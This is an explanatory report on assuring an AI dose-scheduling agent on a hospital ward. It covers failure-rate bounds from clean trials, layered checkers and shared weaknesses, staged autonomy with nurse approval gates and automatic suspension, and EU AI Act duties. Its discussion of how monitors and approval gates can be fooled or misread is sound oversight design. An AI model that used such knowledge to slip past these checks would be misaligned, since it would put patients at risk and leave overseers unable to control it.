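When a complete check is impossible, the builder has to run trials and estimate the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. The last column below shows how long a ward making 100 decisions a day would take to collect the trials.

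| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.4 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 14 hours |
| 598 | 0.5% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 8 years |

So 3,000 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the ward would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure in any ten-day period. Testing alone can't realistically establish a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is one reason to put several safeguards around the model.

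*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, or 105 if two fail. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance and not extend the test after a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. A month's 3,000 decisions might involve only 100 patients, and if errors cluster by patient, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3%. The total must also count only runs of the system that will be used, and VerAct's 28,080 episodes may not all meet that condition.

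A builder who tries many settings on the same cases and reports the best result will overstate how well the system works. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids this by choosing a confidence threshold on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on 375 others. Cases below the threshold go to human reviewers. The method calculates a confidence bound for the cases the system handles but assumes a success rate for the reviewers, so a hospital would have to measure its reviewers' success rate separately. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests many rules for releasing answers together, adjusts for the number of rules, and picks the one that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a set limit.

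### When the figure no longer applies

The 3/n bound assumes that future cases resemble the trials. Suppose the system fails in 1 in 50 cases for patients who come from the emergency department and in 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. If 2% of a ward's patients come from the emergency department, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 2,000. If the hospital moves the same system to a ward where half the patients do, the rate rises to about 1 in 100. Separate results for each group would have revealed the problem.

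A new model version is a different system with its own failure rate, even if it scores higher on general tests. Bensalem and colleagues point out that builders can keep the structure of their safeguards after such a change but must re-estimate the probabilities. A new prompt, planner or set of tools can also change the failure rate. The hospital should therefore fix the model version in its contract and treat any unannounced change as a reason to stop using the system.

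*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical bounds for multi-step agents, warns that audits do not test the assumptions behind them. A report that gives a failure rate should therefore state the model version, the dates, the types of patient and how the testers chose the cases.

### How layers combine

Suppose 1% of the model's proposals are harmful and the checker misses 1% of those. Then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 proposals, is harmful and gets through. At the ward's 100 proposals a day, that is one every 100 days. The miss rate must be measured on the harmful proposals this model actually makes. If the model and the checker read the same wrong record, the checker might miss half of the harmful proposals, and 1 in 200 of all proposals would be harmful and get through, or one every two days.

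Even a small shared weakness can cause most of the misses. Suppose 10% of harmful proposals come from doses missing from the chart, and the checker misses all of these and 1% of the rest. It then misses 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of harmful proposals, so about 1 proposal in 900 is harmful and gets through. Improving the checker's arithmetic would barely change this. A nurse who approves the dose from the same chart would not help much, but one who asks the patient about earlier tablets might.

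The builder should run the whole system on the charts with deleted doses to find the shared weakness, because proposing 2,000 mg when the record is accurate tests only the easy case.

### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues argue in a May 2026 position paper that safe agents need at least three layers of checks. Their example is a robot in a care home. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. When sensor data arrives, the second layer checks that the robot is approved to work in current conditions, for example that a room has not been closed for a clinical procedure. The third layer controls the robot's speed and force while it moves.

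Each check depends on information that does not exist at the earlier stage, so no single check made before the robot starts can replace all three. This part of the argument is convincing and supports repeating the dose check at the bedside. But the number three follows from the properties the paper chose for its definition of safety, and the paper reports no experiments. It also counts one program that runs the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes the claim very hard to disprove. A dose scheduler has no moving parts, so it may need a different division.

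Each of these layers protects a different property, so all of them must work, whereas with a model and a back-up checker only one has to. With the paper's illustrative figures, the chance that every layer works is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%, if they fail independently. Strengthening one layer can't fully make up for a weak one. If the layers' failures tend to coincide, fewer cases have any failure, but when a model and its back-up tend to fail together, more harm gets through. A builder has to know which arrangement applies before combining the numbers.

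The numerical example also contains a mistake. The paper calls one formula a lower bound on safety, but the formula gives 83.0%, more than the 82.6% that the paper calls exact. The formula is an upper bound because it leaves out a correction for all three layers failing together. The 85.7% figure is also supposed to be exact, but it differs from 82.6% because the assumed inputs are inconsistent.

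### Extending trust in stages

No single test covers everything, so a hospital can give the system more freedom as evidence accumulates. The stages below are a proposal for the ward, whose staff would have to set the exact limits.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence for moving on | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes doses for past cases whose complete charts arrived later | 3,000 independent cases with no harmful proposal passing the checker | A harmful proposal passes |
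| Silent running | Makes live proposals that staff do not see | Current data, and independent review of every disagreement with staff | Missing or late records |
| Advice | Shows proposals to staff, who make the decision | Staff reject planted errors and decide at least as well as before | Staff accept planted errors |
| Gated action | Prepares orders that a nurse must release | Few rejections, each explained, and no harmful order in a random sample of approvals | A harmful order reaches a patient |
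| Limited autonomy | Moves future dose times within fixed limits, while a nurse still releases each dose | None, because the limits stay in place | New model version, new patient group or unexplained rise in refusals |

Replay and silent running show what the system would do without a person correcting it. But they test only one decision at a time, because the patient's next state depends on what staff did. If the model would have given a dose at 17:00 and staff waited until 19:00, the record at 21:00 shows the effect of the later dose. The ward needs simulated patients to test a whole night of the model's own decisions. It also needs a rule for what to do if the silent system detects an overdose that staff have missed.

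Results from the gated stage are easy to misread. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate its authors developed for software agents, which lets some types of action proceed without review after a run of clean approvals. The paper points out that such a run may reflect the reviewer's performance instead of the agent's. If a nurse rejects every bad order, the approved orders will all look good no matter how many bad ones the model proposes. The ward should count each rejection as a failure of the model and have someone else review a random sample of the approvals.

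According to the paper itself, the gate's default of ten clean approvals is far too few. The proposed thresholds are 29 for reading files or editing documents (tolerating a 10% failure rate), 59 for running ordinary commands (5%) and 149 for changes such as merging code (2%). A rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that fails 5% of the time would need an average of 392 reviews to reach 59 clean ones in a row. This makes the method practical only for frequent actions. Thirteen types of action, including deleting data destructively and using credentials, always need approval because they can't be undone, even if the agent has a clean record. For the same reason, a nurse still releases each dose at the ward's last stage.

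Withdrawal should be quicker than promotion, so a person should sign each promotion, but a program can return the system to an earlier stage at once. Suppose the checker normally refuses an average of two proposals a day. If refusals are independent, eight or more in one day would happen by chance about once in two and a half years, so the program could suspend the system at eight and call someone to investigate. Staff also need regular practice at scheduling doses by hand, or they won't be able to take over.

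### Duties under the EU AI Act

These stages would produce much of the evidence that the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires for high-risk systems, although the Act does not prescribe them. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An approval gate would be weak evidence of such oversight if nurses clicked through it without reading.

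Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no general minimum, so providers must justify a figure for the intended use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the Act's formal check that a system meets the rules. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it and report the problem if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

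These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the new date is 2 August 2028, which would probably apply to a dose scheduler that counts as a medical device. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.
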